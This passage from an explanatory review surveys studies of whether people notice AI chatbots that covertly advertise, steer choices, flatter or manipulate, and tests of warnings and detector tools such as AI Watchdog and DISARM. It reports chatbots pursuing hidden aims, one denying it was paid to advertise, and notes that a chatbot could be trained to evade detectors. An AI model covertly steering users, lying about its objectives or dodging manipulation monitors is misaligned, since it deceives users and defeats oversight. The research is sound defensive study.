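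*GenAI Advertising*, the fuller account by Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), shows that people can notice a product in a chatbot's answers without realising that it is an advert. The advertising chatbots promoted a product almost eight times per conversation on average. Depending on the group, between 67% and 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook the promotional links for references and thought the chatbot was drawing on credible sources. In fact, the software had picked each product at random from a list of ten for the topic.

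About half of the people shown the "Sponsored" link didn't notice it. Those who became suspicious tended to question the chatbot instead of clicking the link, but its answers weren't reliable. When one participant asked whether anyone was paying it to advertise, the chatbot said no.

In *Ads That Talk Back*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues, people using GPT-4o with undisclosed adverts gave the highest helpfulness and credibility ratings of the six groups, higher than people using GPT-4o with no adverts. Each group had only about 30 people, so the exact ranking means little, but there is no sign that the hidden adverts put users off. The older GPT-3.5 was clumsier and struggled when users asked it to stop mentioning products. Its users felt most negatively about the products it promoted, and one participant called it "more of a salesperson". If people noticed the adverts partly because the model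 was clumsy, they will find adverts from more capable models harder to detect.

### The early experiment in which most people noticed

*Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024) reports a much higher detection rate than its title suggests. In January 2024, 528 people in the UK spent ten minutes asking a GPT-4 shopping assistant about two Haruki Murakami novels and then chose one. The researchers told the assistant to favour *Norwegian Wood* for half of them and *Kafka on the Shore* for the rest, without lying. Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choice of about 36% of participants.

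Sixty-one percent of participants said afterwards, when asked, that the assistant had tried to influence them. Of those, 96.3% correctly named the book it had been promoting. Someone guessing would name the right book half the time, so if 3.7% named the wrong one, about 7% of those who said yes were guessing. Around 57% of all participants had therefore really noticed.

Steering was easier to notice in this task than in the bookshop. The instructions said that the assistant acted for a hypothetical seller who preferred to sell certain books. Participants could win a £2 bonus for correctly answering whether it was steering them and in which direction. They had only two books to compare, and the assistant mentioned the favoured one nearly twice as often as the other. A shopper with one conversation, thousands of titles and no reason for suspicion would find steering much harder to notice. The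 61% is therefore closer to an estimate of how well people can detect steering when they are looking for it than of how often they notice it in ordinary use.

People who noticed the steering were still significantly more likely to choose the book the assistant was promoting. The effect was larger among those who hadn't noticed, but that difference may have been due to chance (p = 0.09). Participants were asked whether they had noticed only after they chose, so some may have worked out what the assistant was doing only when the questionnaire raised the possibility, too late to affect their choice. This weakens the evidence that people can spot steering and follow it anyway.

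### Problems with measuring detection

The same problem affects every study that asks people about bias at the end. Participants in Tang and colleagues' study first rated the chatbot highly, and mostly began to view the adverts negatively once the survey started asking about products and advertising. Direct questions therefore probably overstate how many people were suspicious while they were using the AI.

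Relying on people to volunteer their suspicions has the opposite fault of undercounting them. Some of Sabour's participants may have had doubts but not thought them worth writing down, or may not have wanted to criticise an adviser that had been pleasant to them. The true rate of suspicion in that study is probably higher than the 8–29% who mentioned it.

Chat logs are a useful third source because they record what people did unprompted. In the advertising study, roughly 18 participants asked the chatbot about the advertising, and 119 had a version that contained adverts. But logs miss people who notice the steering and discount a recommendation without saying so.

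People may also misjudge what influenced their own decisions. Someone who has just chosen a book has a reason to believe they chose it freely. In a study by Herdağdelen and colleagues, more than half of the professional analysts rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, even though the agent's randomly assigned leans predicted most of those recommendations.

How many users appear to notice steering also depends on how the question is worded and which answers count as detection. Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues (2026), in *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, report that of 190 physicians who made harmful decisions with a covertly adversarial AI, 49 said something about it was unusual, but only two suspected systematic steering.

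The most serious gap in the bookshop study and others is the lack of a comparison with an honest assistant. Werner and colleagues left out a version without steering, arguing that its results would fall between those of the two books. That is reasonable for measuring what people chose, but the omission leaves unknown how many people would have accused an honest assistant of steering them, particularly after reading that it worked for a seller. Tang and colleagues did have an advert-free chatbot, but their clearest detection figure is the share of people who noticed the "Sponsored" link, which users of that chatbot never saw.

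Sabour's neutral adviser is the best available control for ordinary users. Only one of the roughly 80 people who talked to it volunteered a suspicion. This suggests that people who raise doubts without prompting are rarely wrong, although one false alarm is too few to estimate the rate precisely. The rate also can't be applied to studies that ask about suspicion directly, because a direct question prompts guesses that people would not have volunteered.

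### What a user's verdict is worth

All these measures have faults, but their results agree reasonably well. Between 8% and 29% of unwarned users reported a suspicion, whether researchers asked them directly or waited for them to speak up. Asking directly probably inflated the share in the bookshop study, while Sabour's figures are probably too low because some users who were suspicious didn't say so. Even after a generous correction to Sabour's figures, many people would still have been steered towards bad options without suspecting it.

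A user's failure to notice anything is therefore very weak evidence that an AI is honest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a shopping assistant has a hidden sales objective, and that users behave as they did in the bookshop. About 22% would report bias if the assistant were persuading them. The 11% or so who reported bias in the two versions without sales talk can serve as a rough false alarm rate. If a user then reports no bias, the chance that the assistant has a hidden objective falls from 10% to about 9%. If the user does report bias, it rises to about 18%, which is a larger change but still leaves the assistant more likely to be honest than not.

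We don't know how far these numbers apply outside the experiments. The participants were choosing a cheap e-book, solving a hypothetical problem or doing practice tasks, and they used an unfamiliar chatbot once. People might be more careful when choosing a mortgage, or less careful with an assistant that has given them good advice for a year. Salvi and colleagues think repeated use could build either trust or scepticism.

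Weak judgements from many users can together provide strong evidence. A gap between 22% and 11% is too small to establish whether one particular user is being steered, but about 170 users of each system would usually be enough to show that users suspect one more than the other. For the concealed chatbot, with 14.6% reporting bias, it would take well over a thousand of each. This requires asking all those users the same question and having a comparable system without the hidden objective. The company that runs the chatbot is best placed to do this, but it may also have given the chatbot that objective.

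## Why is manipulation by an AI hard to notice?

People tend to watch for false statements, a shifty manner or obvious pressure, but an AI can manipulate someone without any of these. Even when it uses a recognisable tactic, the tactic is a poor guide to how much the AI will influence the person. People are also bad at noticing changes in their own opinions. They can have these weaknesses without being gullible in general, and there is a serious argument that they aren't.

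### People are poor lie detectors

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 24,483 people who had tried to tell lies from truths without special equipment or training. On average they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. If half of all statements were lies, only about 55% of their accusations would be correct. Seeing the speaker's face doesn't seem to help much, because people who could only watch did worse than people who could listen.

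The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains the lean towards belief with truth-default theory (2014). He argues that people normally take honesty for granted until something makes them suspicious, such as an apparent motive to lie, a dishonest-looking manner, an incoherent story, a conflict with known facts or a warning from someone else. This habit is sensible when most statements are honest. If 95 in 100 are, someone who believes everything will be right 95% of the time, while someone with the hit and false alarm rates above will be right about 60% of the time.

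An AI with a hidden objective sets off few of these triggers. Users can't see its motive, a text chat gives them no face or voice to read, and its prose is fluent and consistent. They often ask it questions because they don't know the facts, and nobody else is in the conversation to warn them. The theory fits the high detection rate among Werner's book buyers, who knew that their assistant worked for a seller and so could consider its motive.

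People are bad at spotting a deceptive AI even when they know one is present. *RogueAI* (2026) describes a game in which players question AI agents to find the one that is allowed to deceive them. In a three-day public trial in Italian, with 415 completed sessions, players identified the deceptive agent 56.6% of the time. A simple statistical model that used only surface features of the agents' wording identified it 75.6% of the time, so the answers contained clues that the players weren't using. The comparison favours the model, though, because it could learn from many sessions in which the deceptive agent was already known.

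Human liars are also hard to detect. *To Tell The Truth* (Hazra and Majumder, 2023) analysed a television game show whose contestants had reasons to lie to each other. Some algorithms given only the words detected deception about as well as the people in the room, who could see and hear the speakers and had an incentive to get the answer right.

AI systems seem to be better than humans at getting information out of people. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans* describes AISI's experiments with 16,000 people, who played deceptive games and had an incentive to keep a secret if their partner was an AI, and calls the AI systems "superhuman" at extracting the secrets. AISI has also compared how well people and 35 AI models guess hidden facts from 5,060 conversations with honest or lying players. These games suggest that a user may reveal more to an AI than the AI reveals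 to the user, but they don't measure whether people can catch an AI in a lie.

People in lie-detection experiments usually judge a stranger's short statement with no means of checking it, and this is the main objection to applying the 54% figure. In ordinary life, people mostly discover lies later, from physical evidence or from someone else. The figure is therefore a fair guide to how well a chatbot user can detect lies from the conversation alone, but it understates how well they could do by checking other sources.

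### There may be no lie to catch

Being able to spot every lie would not help someone notice manipulation that contains no lies, such as the book chatbot's selective descriptions. A customer would notice what an adviser had left out about a pension fund only if they already knew it, and customers who need an adviser usually don't.

Psychologists call it "paltering" when someone uses true statements to create a false impression. In *Artful Paltering* (2017), Rogers and colleagues found that it was common in negotiations and that many negotiators preferred it to lying. Negotiators who paltered focused on their statements being true, while the people they misled focused on the false impression. An AI that is told not to lie can still palter. Werner's shopping assistant was told not to lie, yet it changed many people's choices.

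In theory, a careful listener can defend against selective emphasis by treating silence as bad news. The economist Paul Milgrom set out the reasoning in 1981. If sellers can prove the quality of what they sell, the seller with the best product will do so. Buyers can then infer that any silent seller has something worse, which gives the second-best seller a reason to speak up, and so on until only the seller with the worst product stays silent. Jin, Luca and Martin tested this in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021) and found that people weren't sceptical enough about what the other side had withheld. The reasoning also only works if the listener knows which way the speaker leans. A shopper who doesn't know that a chatbot favours certain books can't tell which of its omissions matter.

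Arguments pose a similar problem, because a good argument looks the same whatever the reason for making it. Anthropic's analysts could not have worked out from the coding agent's points that its side had been assigned by a coin flip.

AI manipulation still relies heavily on lies in some settings. GPT-4o was much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when Costello and colleagues restricted it to accurate arguments, so the unrestricted conversations often contained a lie to catch. Yet participants whom the AI had misled reported more trust in AI afterwards than those whose conspiracy beliefs it had tried to correct. The absence of lies better explains how AI steers people unnoticed in shopping and advice, where each option has real merits, than how it gets them to believe something false.

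### People argue back less with an AI

Arguing back is one way to test a claim, since it forces the other side to defend its weak points. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, reports experiments in which people argued back less when they thought their partner was an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to a chatbot and others that it was another participant. An AI wrote all the replies, and was instructed to persuade each person of the opposite of their initial view. Those who believed they were talking to an AI also changed their minds more.

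The likely reason is that people see no point in trying to change an AI's mind. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people. Many said that an AI can't hold an opinion, or that its position is hard-coded. Someone who disagrees with a friend wants to win the friend over, and in the process comes up with reasons for their own view. They have less motive to do this with a chatbot.

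The researchers varied only the partner's supposed identity, so the experiments are good evidence that what people believe about their partner changes how they behave. It's harder to establish that people were easier to persuade *because* they argued less, since the researchers didn't assign anyone to argue more or less. People might also have trusted the AI more, and so had less to argue about.

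Other research suggests that Tomaino's effect doesn't extend to every subject. In *Dialogues with Large Language Models Reduce Conspiracy Beliefs* (2025), Boissin and colleagues found that an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories about as well when people thought they were talking to a human. Participants in that kind of experiment start by explaining why they believe the theory, so they argue for their own view whether they think they're talking to a human or an AI. Someone with a mild preference for morning exercise may need more prompting to defend it. Tomaino's effect also can't easily explain why the AI beat champion debaters, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell people whether their persuader was a human or an AI, although some may have guessed from the speed and length of the replies.

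Even if people did argue with AI more, it might not protect them. MIT Sloan describes a study of Boston Consulting Group employees who used an AI model on a business case and tried to validate its suggestions. The model argued more strongly for its original answer as they challenged it harder. Arguing with such a system may prompt it to produce more reasons for believing it.

### Recognisable tactics are a poor guide to effect

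People often try to protect themselves from manipulation by learning its tactics, such as flattery, false urgency and appeals to guilt. This would work best if the conversations that contained those tactics also changed people's minds the most. In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) used a dataset called PUPPET to test whether they did.

In one study, 1,035 people in the US and the UK each chose an everyday question to discuss with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some of the assistants had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial, and instructions to use manipulative tactics. For example, someone might ask whether mental health apps help, and the assistant might secretly promote the idea that paid tools work better than free ones. Participants rated their belief in a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

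Giving the assistant a hidden harmful aim roughly doubled people's odds of moving towards the harmful belief. But when the researchers ran four existing systems for detecting manipulation or rating persuasion on the transcripts, the scores barely correlated with how much each person's belief had changed. Eight of the nine scores, including those for deception, manipulation and the use of unethical strategies, had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. The ninth, an overall rating of how persuasive the AI was, had a correlation of 0.137, which accounts for about 2% of the variation.

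These figures probably make tactics look slightly less important than they are. The researchers compared the scores with the size of the belief change regardless of its direction, so a person who moved away from the AI's advice counted the same as one who followed it. Labelling errors would also weaken any real correlation, and the tactics are hard to label consistently. Two trained annotators who independently named the tactic in each of 98 turns agreed on only 55% of them. The detectors were AI-based, so the results don't show what the participants noticed.

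The experiments by Akbulut and by Sabour and colleagues found no consistent benefit from manipulative tactics. In Hackenburg's experiments, the number of factual claims seemed to matter most, and making many factual claims doesn't look like a tactic.

The transcripts contained some information about how much people would change their ratings. Shen and colleagues gave four AI models each conversation and the person's initial rating, and asked them to predict the final one. The predicted changes correlated with the real ones at 0.38 to 0.46. Part of this success may come from the initial rating alone, because someone who starts at 95 has more room to move down than up. The models' typical error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale, so even with the whole transcript and the initial rating, they could make only a rough guess.

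### People misjudge their own susceptibility

People need to remember accurately what they thought before a conversation to notice that it changed their mind. In *The Hidden Impact of Conspiracy Theories* (Douglas and Sutton, 2008), people read conspiracy theories about the death of Princess Diana, then estimated how much their own views and their classmates' views had changed. They were fairly accurate about their classmates but underestimated the change in themselves. They seem to have remembered their earlier views as closer to their new ones than they really were.

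This error would make influence hard to notice even if the AI did nothing to hide it. Someone who believes they have always leaned towards the sponsored book sees no change of mind to explain. The error also fits Anthropic's trial, in which most of the analysts felt that the final recommendation was more their own than the agent's.

People also judge an AI's bias partly by whether it agrees with them. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Rathje and colleagues had people discuss political topics with chatbots that either validated or challenged their views. Short conversations with the validating chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and more confident, yet people saw these chatbots as unbiased and the challenging ones as highly biased. Opinions shifted mainly because the chatbots chose facts one-sidedly, while the validation mainly made the conversations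 more enjoyable.

Cheng and colleagues (2025) found similar results for personal disputes in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. Participants discussed conflicts from their own lives with an AI. A flattering AI made them more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted it more than an AI that didn't flatter them, and rated its answers as better.

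None of these chatbots was secretly trying to sell anything, so the studies show that people misperceive bias, not that they miss hidden objectives. But they suggest that a hidden objective will be hardest to spot when the AI can pursue it while mostly agreeing with the user. People readily noticed the persuasive aim of Velez's open chatbot, which argued against what they already thought. An AI secretly trying to sell a fitness tracker could agree with a user about their goals, diet and problems at work, and disagree only about which tracker to buy.

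### The case that people are hard to fool

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than this research suggests. If they believed whatever others told them, liars would exploit them constantly and listening would stop being worthwhile. So people check new claims against what they already believe, examine the reasons for them, and consider whether the source is competent and what it stands to gain. Mercier accepts that people are bad at detecting lies from someone's manner, but thinks they seldom rely on manner to judge what they hear. He thinks they more often make the mistake of rejecting good information than of accepting bad information.

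Some findings on AI fit the view that people are vigilant. Eight weeks of hidden arguments barely changed anyone's opinion of basic income, and Tadepalli finds no sign of mass AI persuasion outside the laboratory. The failure of manipulative tactics such as flattery and fear is arguably evidence of vigilance too, since people may be discounting them and responding to the evidence instead. Costello and colleagues point out that strong arguments move people more than weak ones, and their AI produced large changes of belief more often when debunking a conspiracy theory than when promoting one.

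Other findings are harder to reconcile with the idea that people are vigilant. Vigilant people should respond mainly to accurate claims, but in Hackenburg's experiments the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. Vigilant people should also trust an adviser less after it misleads them, but Costello's participants trusted it more.

The conflict is smaller than it looks, because each of Mercier's checks works only under certain conditions. Prior knowledge helps only if the user has some, and the participants in the conspiracy experiments had all chosen theories they were unsure about. Examining the reasons helps only if bad advice comes with bad reasons, and an AI can usually find plausible ones. Considering the source's interests helps only if the user can tell what they are. Voters thinking about a familiar political issue can often make all three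 checks, which may be why they are hard to persuade. Someone asking a chatbot to choose between two unfamiliar pension funds may be just as vigilant but have nothing to check the answer against.

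## Do warnings, training and automatic detectors help?

Telling people that they are talking to an AI barely protects them, and general warnings that the AI may be biased help only slightly more. People resist much better when they learn what a particular AI is trying to make them believe. But someone has to find that out first. In the experiments with the best results, the researchers already knew because they had written the AI's instructions.

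### Labels and warnings before the conversation

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested whether this knowledge weakens a chatbot's influence. They had 1,500 UK adults discuss a policy with a chatbot presented as campaign outreach. The chatbot's instructions were the same for everyone, and only the information on the screen varied.

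Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a label and by 13.1 with a prominent "AI-generated" label. Almost everyone remembered the label, but they learned nothing new from it, because at least 98% of people in every group knew they had been talking to an AI.

A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included the position it would argue for, its method and a command to hide its aim. Support in that group rose by only 6.3 points. These people also reported arguing back more and rated the conversation as more manipulative. Everyone in the experiment knew that a campaign was behind the chatbot, so reading the instructions gave people some protection beyond that knowledge.

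It is less clear why this disclosure worked when the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop had so little effect. The order to conceal the aim may have alarmed people, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr didn't test each part of the disclosure separately. People could also fall back on their original view of the policy, while a shopper who distrusts a chatbot's advice still has thousands of unfamiliar books to choose from.

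Labels don't seem to help with written messages either, even though readers often can't tell whether an AI wrote them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four little-discussed policies. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Telling people that an AI had written the message changed this effect by about 0.1 points compared with telling them nothing, although nearly 95% of them believed it.

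The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes some earlier experiments in which people judged AI-labelled arguments less persuasive, or thought less of their source. But people can think less of a source and still accept its argument, so these lower ratings don't establish that the labels protected anyone.

Warnings about flattery have a similar problem. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot instructed to treat their behaviour as justified. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation saying that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the chatbot less and found it less objective than people who saw no banner. But they were about as sure that they had been in the right, and no more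 willing to repair the relationship.

Ibrahim and colleagues warn that such labels may give "a false sense of protection". One explanation they offer is that the banner changed people's considered opinion of the chatbot but not their feeling of being understood, which they rated just as highly. The results don't rule out a small benefit. The sternest warning lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations, which was statistically significant, and people's certainty that they were right by 0.09, which was not. These effects are nearly the same size, so the warning's effects on people's opinion of the chatbot and on its influence over them may differ less than they seem to.

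### Warnings about biased writing assistants

An AI can also influence people by suggesting what to write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some of them had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

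A newer study, led by researchers at Cornell University, tested whether warnings stop biased autocomplete from shifting people's opinions. More than 2,500 people wrote short essays on subjects such as the death penalty, some with biased autocomplete suggestions. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the suggestions moved people's opinions by almost half a point on a five-point scale, and about three-quarters of the people who received AI help called it reasonable and balanced. The researchers warned people about the bias either before or after they wrote, but neither warning helped, the information scientist Mor Naaman told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

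Even people who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards the AI's position. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a possible reason. It found that people writing with an AI spend less effort retrieving ideas from memory and more on judging and developing the AI's ideas. A warning might make someone judge each suggestion more strictly, but it wouldn't supply the arguments they would have thought of on their own. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help.

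People who are told that an AI has distorted their writing may still accept the distortion. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) report that AI help changed how the writers of political paragraphs came across, for example by making them seem more opinionated. Writers objected to many of these distortions but still preferred the AI-assisted text after learning about them. That choice may be reasonable if the text is otherwise better.

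### Training people in advance

Training might do better than a one-line warning because it can teach people what to look for and what to do about it. In *Think First, Verify Always*, Aydin (2025) tested a three-minute lesson that taught people to reason for themselves before relying on an AI and to check important information against independent sources before acting. Seventy-six Americans took this lesson, and 75 took one of the same length on software updates, backups and passwords. On a quiz about AI-related threats, the first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%.

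This is weak evidence that the lesson protects people from manipulation. No AI tried to manipulate the participants, and the study didn't check whether they remembered the lesson later. On the questions about awareness of threats, the gap was only 4 points and could easily be due to chance. The largest gain, 16 points, was on ethical questions, where participants earned marks for applying the principles the lesson had just taught.

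There is more research on training people to recognise misinformation. "Inoculation", or "prebunking", shows people weakened examples of misleading tactics before they meet the real thing. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 33 experiments with 37,075 people in which inoculation improved discernment without making people distrust everything. It also cites five studies in which training about emotional manipulation helped people identify the tactic, but helped them tell true from false only when the researchers also prompted them to think about accuracy. Most of this research used fixed material such as social media posts, which can't adapt to the reader as a chatbot can.

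General education about AI may not be enough either. *Resistance Against Manipulative AI* (Wilczyński, Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and Biecek, 2024) recommends it as the long-term answer, but the paper's quiz game gives little reason to expect much from it. Players knew that some of the AI's hints were misleading, yet they followed about a third of the misleading ones. The researchers detected no difference between visitors to an event attended mainly by high school students and participants at a machine-learning conference, although the conference group played only 48 games. Players who had seen a higher share of truthful hints were more likely to fall for a false one, so an AI that is usually truthful may weaken the caution that training creates.

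### AI Watchdog: an alert at the moment of manipulation

AI Watchdog puts a cartoon dog beside the chat window. After each exchange, a separate AI model checks the chatbot's reply for five kinds of manipulation: flattery, favouring a brand, claiming human feelings or memories, slipping in topics the user didn't ask about, and encouraging something harmful. If the model detects one, the dog barks and the program displays the suspected tactic. It also prompts the user to reconsider the exchange, but leaves the decision to them.

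In a test by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, 150 Americans in five groups of 30 used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. Ten of the chatbot's 28 replies contained scripted manipulation, and participants made a choice after each of the ten. In one, the chatbot warmly praised a hotel and described a cheaper, better-rated one in a single flat sentence. Participants could flag any reply they thought was manipulative.

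| Help given | Manipulative replies flagged | AI's steer followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Briefing on the five tactics beforehand | 10.0% | 60.0% |
| Briefing, plus writing an example of a tactic | 10.7% | 59.3% |
| Alert that the user could dismiss | 4.3% | 53.7% |
| Alert that required a written reply | 0.7% | 63.0% |

Only the dismissible alerts reduced compliance by a statistically significant amount. Half of the people without help chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who got these alerts. The briefings cut compliance by about 12 points, which narrowly missed significance. The groups were too small to show that alerts work better than briefings.

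The compulsory written reply gave no detectable extra benefit, although the researchers had expected it to protect people best by forcing them to stop and think. Compliance was 9 points higher than with the dismissible alert, but that difference could be chance, so the reply requirement may not have done any harm. The program accepted a reply of any length, so people could type a word or two just to get back to their task.

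Across all the groups, 80% of people flagged none of the manipulative replies. The dismissible alert changed people's choices without making them flag more replies or see the chatbot as more manipulative afterwards. It may have interrupted them long enough to compare the options. But flagging is an imperfect measure of noticing here, because someone who has just seen the alert may see no reason to flag the same reply themselves.

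When the researchers compared tactics, they also found that noticing manipulation did not always mean resisting it. People flagged the chatbot's claims to have human feelings or memories more often than any other tactic, at 14%, but still followed its suggestion 73% of the time in those cases.

### DISARM: an explanation of the tactic and the aim

DISARM, the interface that Smith and colleagues tested on 488 people, gives more explanation. After the AI's third reply, a notice warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest message: emotional, cognitive or social. From then on, a small tag appears under each manipulative reply. Users can open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them, and the hidden incentive it may serve. A summary keeps count across the whole conversation.

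Participants chose a topic they were unsure about, and the AI tried to make them believe something harmful about it. For example, it might push someone who wanted help managing money towards high-risk decisions. Beliefs moved 15.3 points on a 100-point scale towards the AI's position without DISARM and 3.3 points with it, which is the 78% reduction. DISARM had this effect even though people had already read three of the AI's replies before the first notice appeared.

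Most people didn't confront the AI. DISARM users simply carried on with the conversation in about 40% of their messages, argued with the advice in 28%, and challenged the AI's motives in fewer than 5%. Smith and colleagues worry that the interface could become a "protective honeypot" that makes people feel safe to keep talking to a manipulative AI when they would do better to leave.

### Why the two tools got different results

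The headline figures for DISARM and AI Watchdog measure different things, so they don't show that DISARM is far more effective. DISARM reduced the shift in people's beliefs by 78%. AI Watchdog's alerts cut the share of choices that went the chatbot's way from 71.7% to 53.7%, a fall of a quarter, but some people would have made those choices without any steering. If, say, 40% of choices would have gone that way anyway, the steering added about 32 points and the alerts removed 18 of them, more than half. The real figure is unknown because the experiment had no honest chatbot for comparison.

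DISARM also had much better information than AI Watchdog. Before each reply, the manipulative AI wrote a plan that named the tactic and hidden incentive it would use, and the software took its tags from that plan. AI Watchdog had only the text of the conversation, as would any tool for ordinary users.

DISARM also revealed what the AI was trying to achieve, while AI Watchdog named only the suspected tactic. Revealing the goal may matter more than DISARM's detailed explanations. In the PUPPET research, an AI's tactics poorly predicted how much it changed people's beliefs, so naming them seems unlikely to be the main source of protection. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr halved their chatbot's influence by disclosing its instructions once, with no commentary on individual messages. Smith and colleagues tested DISARM only as a whole, so nobody yet knows whether a single sentence stating the AI's goal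 would have worked as well.

### When the detector is wrong

Smith and colleagues also tried to build a version that didn't need the AI's plan. Two of the researchers labelled 100 replies by hand, and an AI classifier labelled the same replies from the text alone. On a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the classifier's agreement with the researchers was between 0.01 and 0.11. The researchers agreed with each other only moderately, at 0.35 to 0.49, so part of the problem is that manipulation is hard to define. They abandoned the classifier, so the 78% figure is closer to an estimate of what a very accurate detector could achieve than of what anyone could use today.

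It also comes from only one kind of manipulator, an AI that had an explicit harmful goal, chose from a known list of 17 tactics, and had no reason to evade the tool. An AI that had picked up a bias in training might have no plan for the tool to detect, and a company could train a chatbot to avoid whatever a popular detector flags.

AI Watchdog's classifier did much better, partly because the manipulation in its experiment was scripted. In the group with dismissible alerts, it caught about 87% of the scripted manipulation and flagged about 23% of the other replies. A few of those may have contained unscripted manipulation, but human reviewers found any in only about 2% of a sample of such replies.

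That performance was good enough when more than a third of the chatbot's replies were manipulative. If only 1 in 100 were, more than 95% of the same detector's warnings would be false alarms. Users who kept heeding the warnings would reject a lot of sound advice.

Users also have to trust a detector that is itself an AI. Poonsiriwong and colleagues describe theirs as "a second layer of persuasion", because it changed people's decisions without making them any more aware of manipulation. A company could use the same design to steer people away from its competitors. The detector also has to read every message, so it could learn which users are easiest to influence. The researchers recommend running it on the user's own device and having an independent party audit it. These precautions are sensible, but users can't do the audit themselves, so they would have to rely on the auditor's judgement.

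### Do these tools cause distrust of good advice?

Neither experiment shows whether the tool helped people recognise manipulation or just made them reject all AI advice, because neither included a consistently honest chatbot. DISARM users rated the AI as less ethical, less reliable and less capable than other participants did. Those ratings were fair for a manipulative AI, but a tool that made people reject all advice would have produced them too. AI Watchdog's participants also made choices after ordinary replies, which could have shown whether the alerts made them more likely to refuse everything, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues don't report those choices.

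By the end of the DISARM experiment, people's trust in AI assistants in general had fallen whether or not they had used the tool. The only clear difference was that DISARM users lost more of their belief that assistants have users' best interests at heart. But by then the researchers had told everyone about the manipulation, so the tool's own effect on trust is hard to isolate.

Disclosing an AI's aim weakens its good arguments along with its bad ones. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot argued from facts and evidence, and the disclosure reduced its estimated influence on all 60 policies they tested. Some of those policies presumably deserved more support. The disclosure also made people less accepting of the campaign's methods and more in favour of penalising it. A health service that openly used a chatbot to encourage vaccination might lose influence and approval in the same way, while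 a dishonest campaign could avoid this by lying about its chatbot's instructions. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be legally binding and open to audit.

A better test would give DISARM to people talking to an honest adviser and deliberately mislabel some of the adviser's replies as manipulative. If people ignored good advice whenever it was tagged, DISARM would be protecting them only by getting them to follow its tags.

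### After the conversation

Learning about manipulation afterwards seems to help less than learning about it at the time. At the end of the DISARM experiment, the researchers revealed the AI's hidden incentive to everyone. People who had talked to the AI without the tool lowered their opinion of its advice, but still rated it more favourably than DISARM users did on every measure. The researchers didn't ask about the original belief again, so the experiment doesn't show whether it recovered.

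The writing-assistant study measured people's opinions after a late warning and found that the AI's influence remained. In the bookshop study, the number of readers keeping their book fell by only about one in seven after they learned which titles were sponsored. The conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues had a much better result, with belief falling below its starting point, but a second AI also rebutted the false claims one by one.

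This is probably because discrediting a source doesn't make people forget its arguments. People who learn that an adviser was biased still remember its case for the expensive fund and may never have heard the case against it. A rebuttal gives them that case, but Costello's participants got the revelation and the rebuttal together, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

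## Do experts resist better than ordinary users?

Experts catch more of an AI's outright mistakes than novices do, though they still miss many. There is little evidence that they are better at resisting an AI that steers them toward one reasonable option over another. The most direct test so far is the trial in which coin flips determined what an AI coding agent recommended to professional analysts.

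### Fifty analysts and a farming cooperative

Herdağdelen and colleagues asked analysts to advise the board of a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or drop an optional advisory service. The board wanted to expand the service if it raised farm productivity by about 3 to 4%, but hadn't said how to measure productivity.

The most detailed account is 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese technology article with an excitable tone. According to the article, 65% of the 50 analysts had a postgraduate degree or at least six years' experience, and all had passed a test of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. They worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

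One decision was whether to measure productivity by yield per hectare or yield per unit of operating cost. Suppose farms using the service harvest 2% more from each hectare and spend 3% less. The 2% rise in yield per hectare misses the board's target, but yield per unit of cost rises by about 5% (1.02 divided by 0.97), which beats it. Both measures are defensible, since a cooperative short of land might care more about yield per hectare, and one short of cash about yield per unit of cost.

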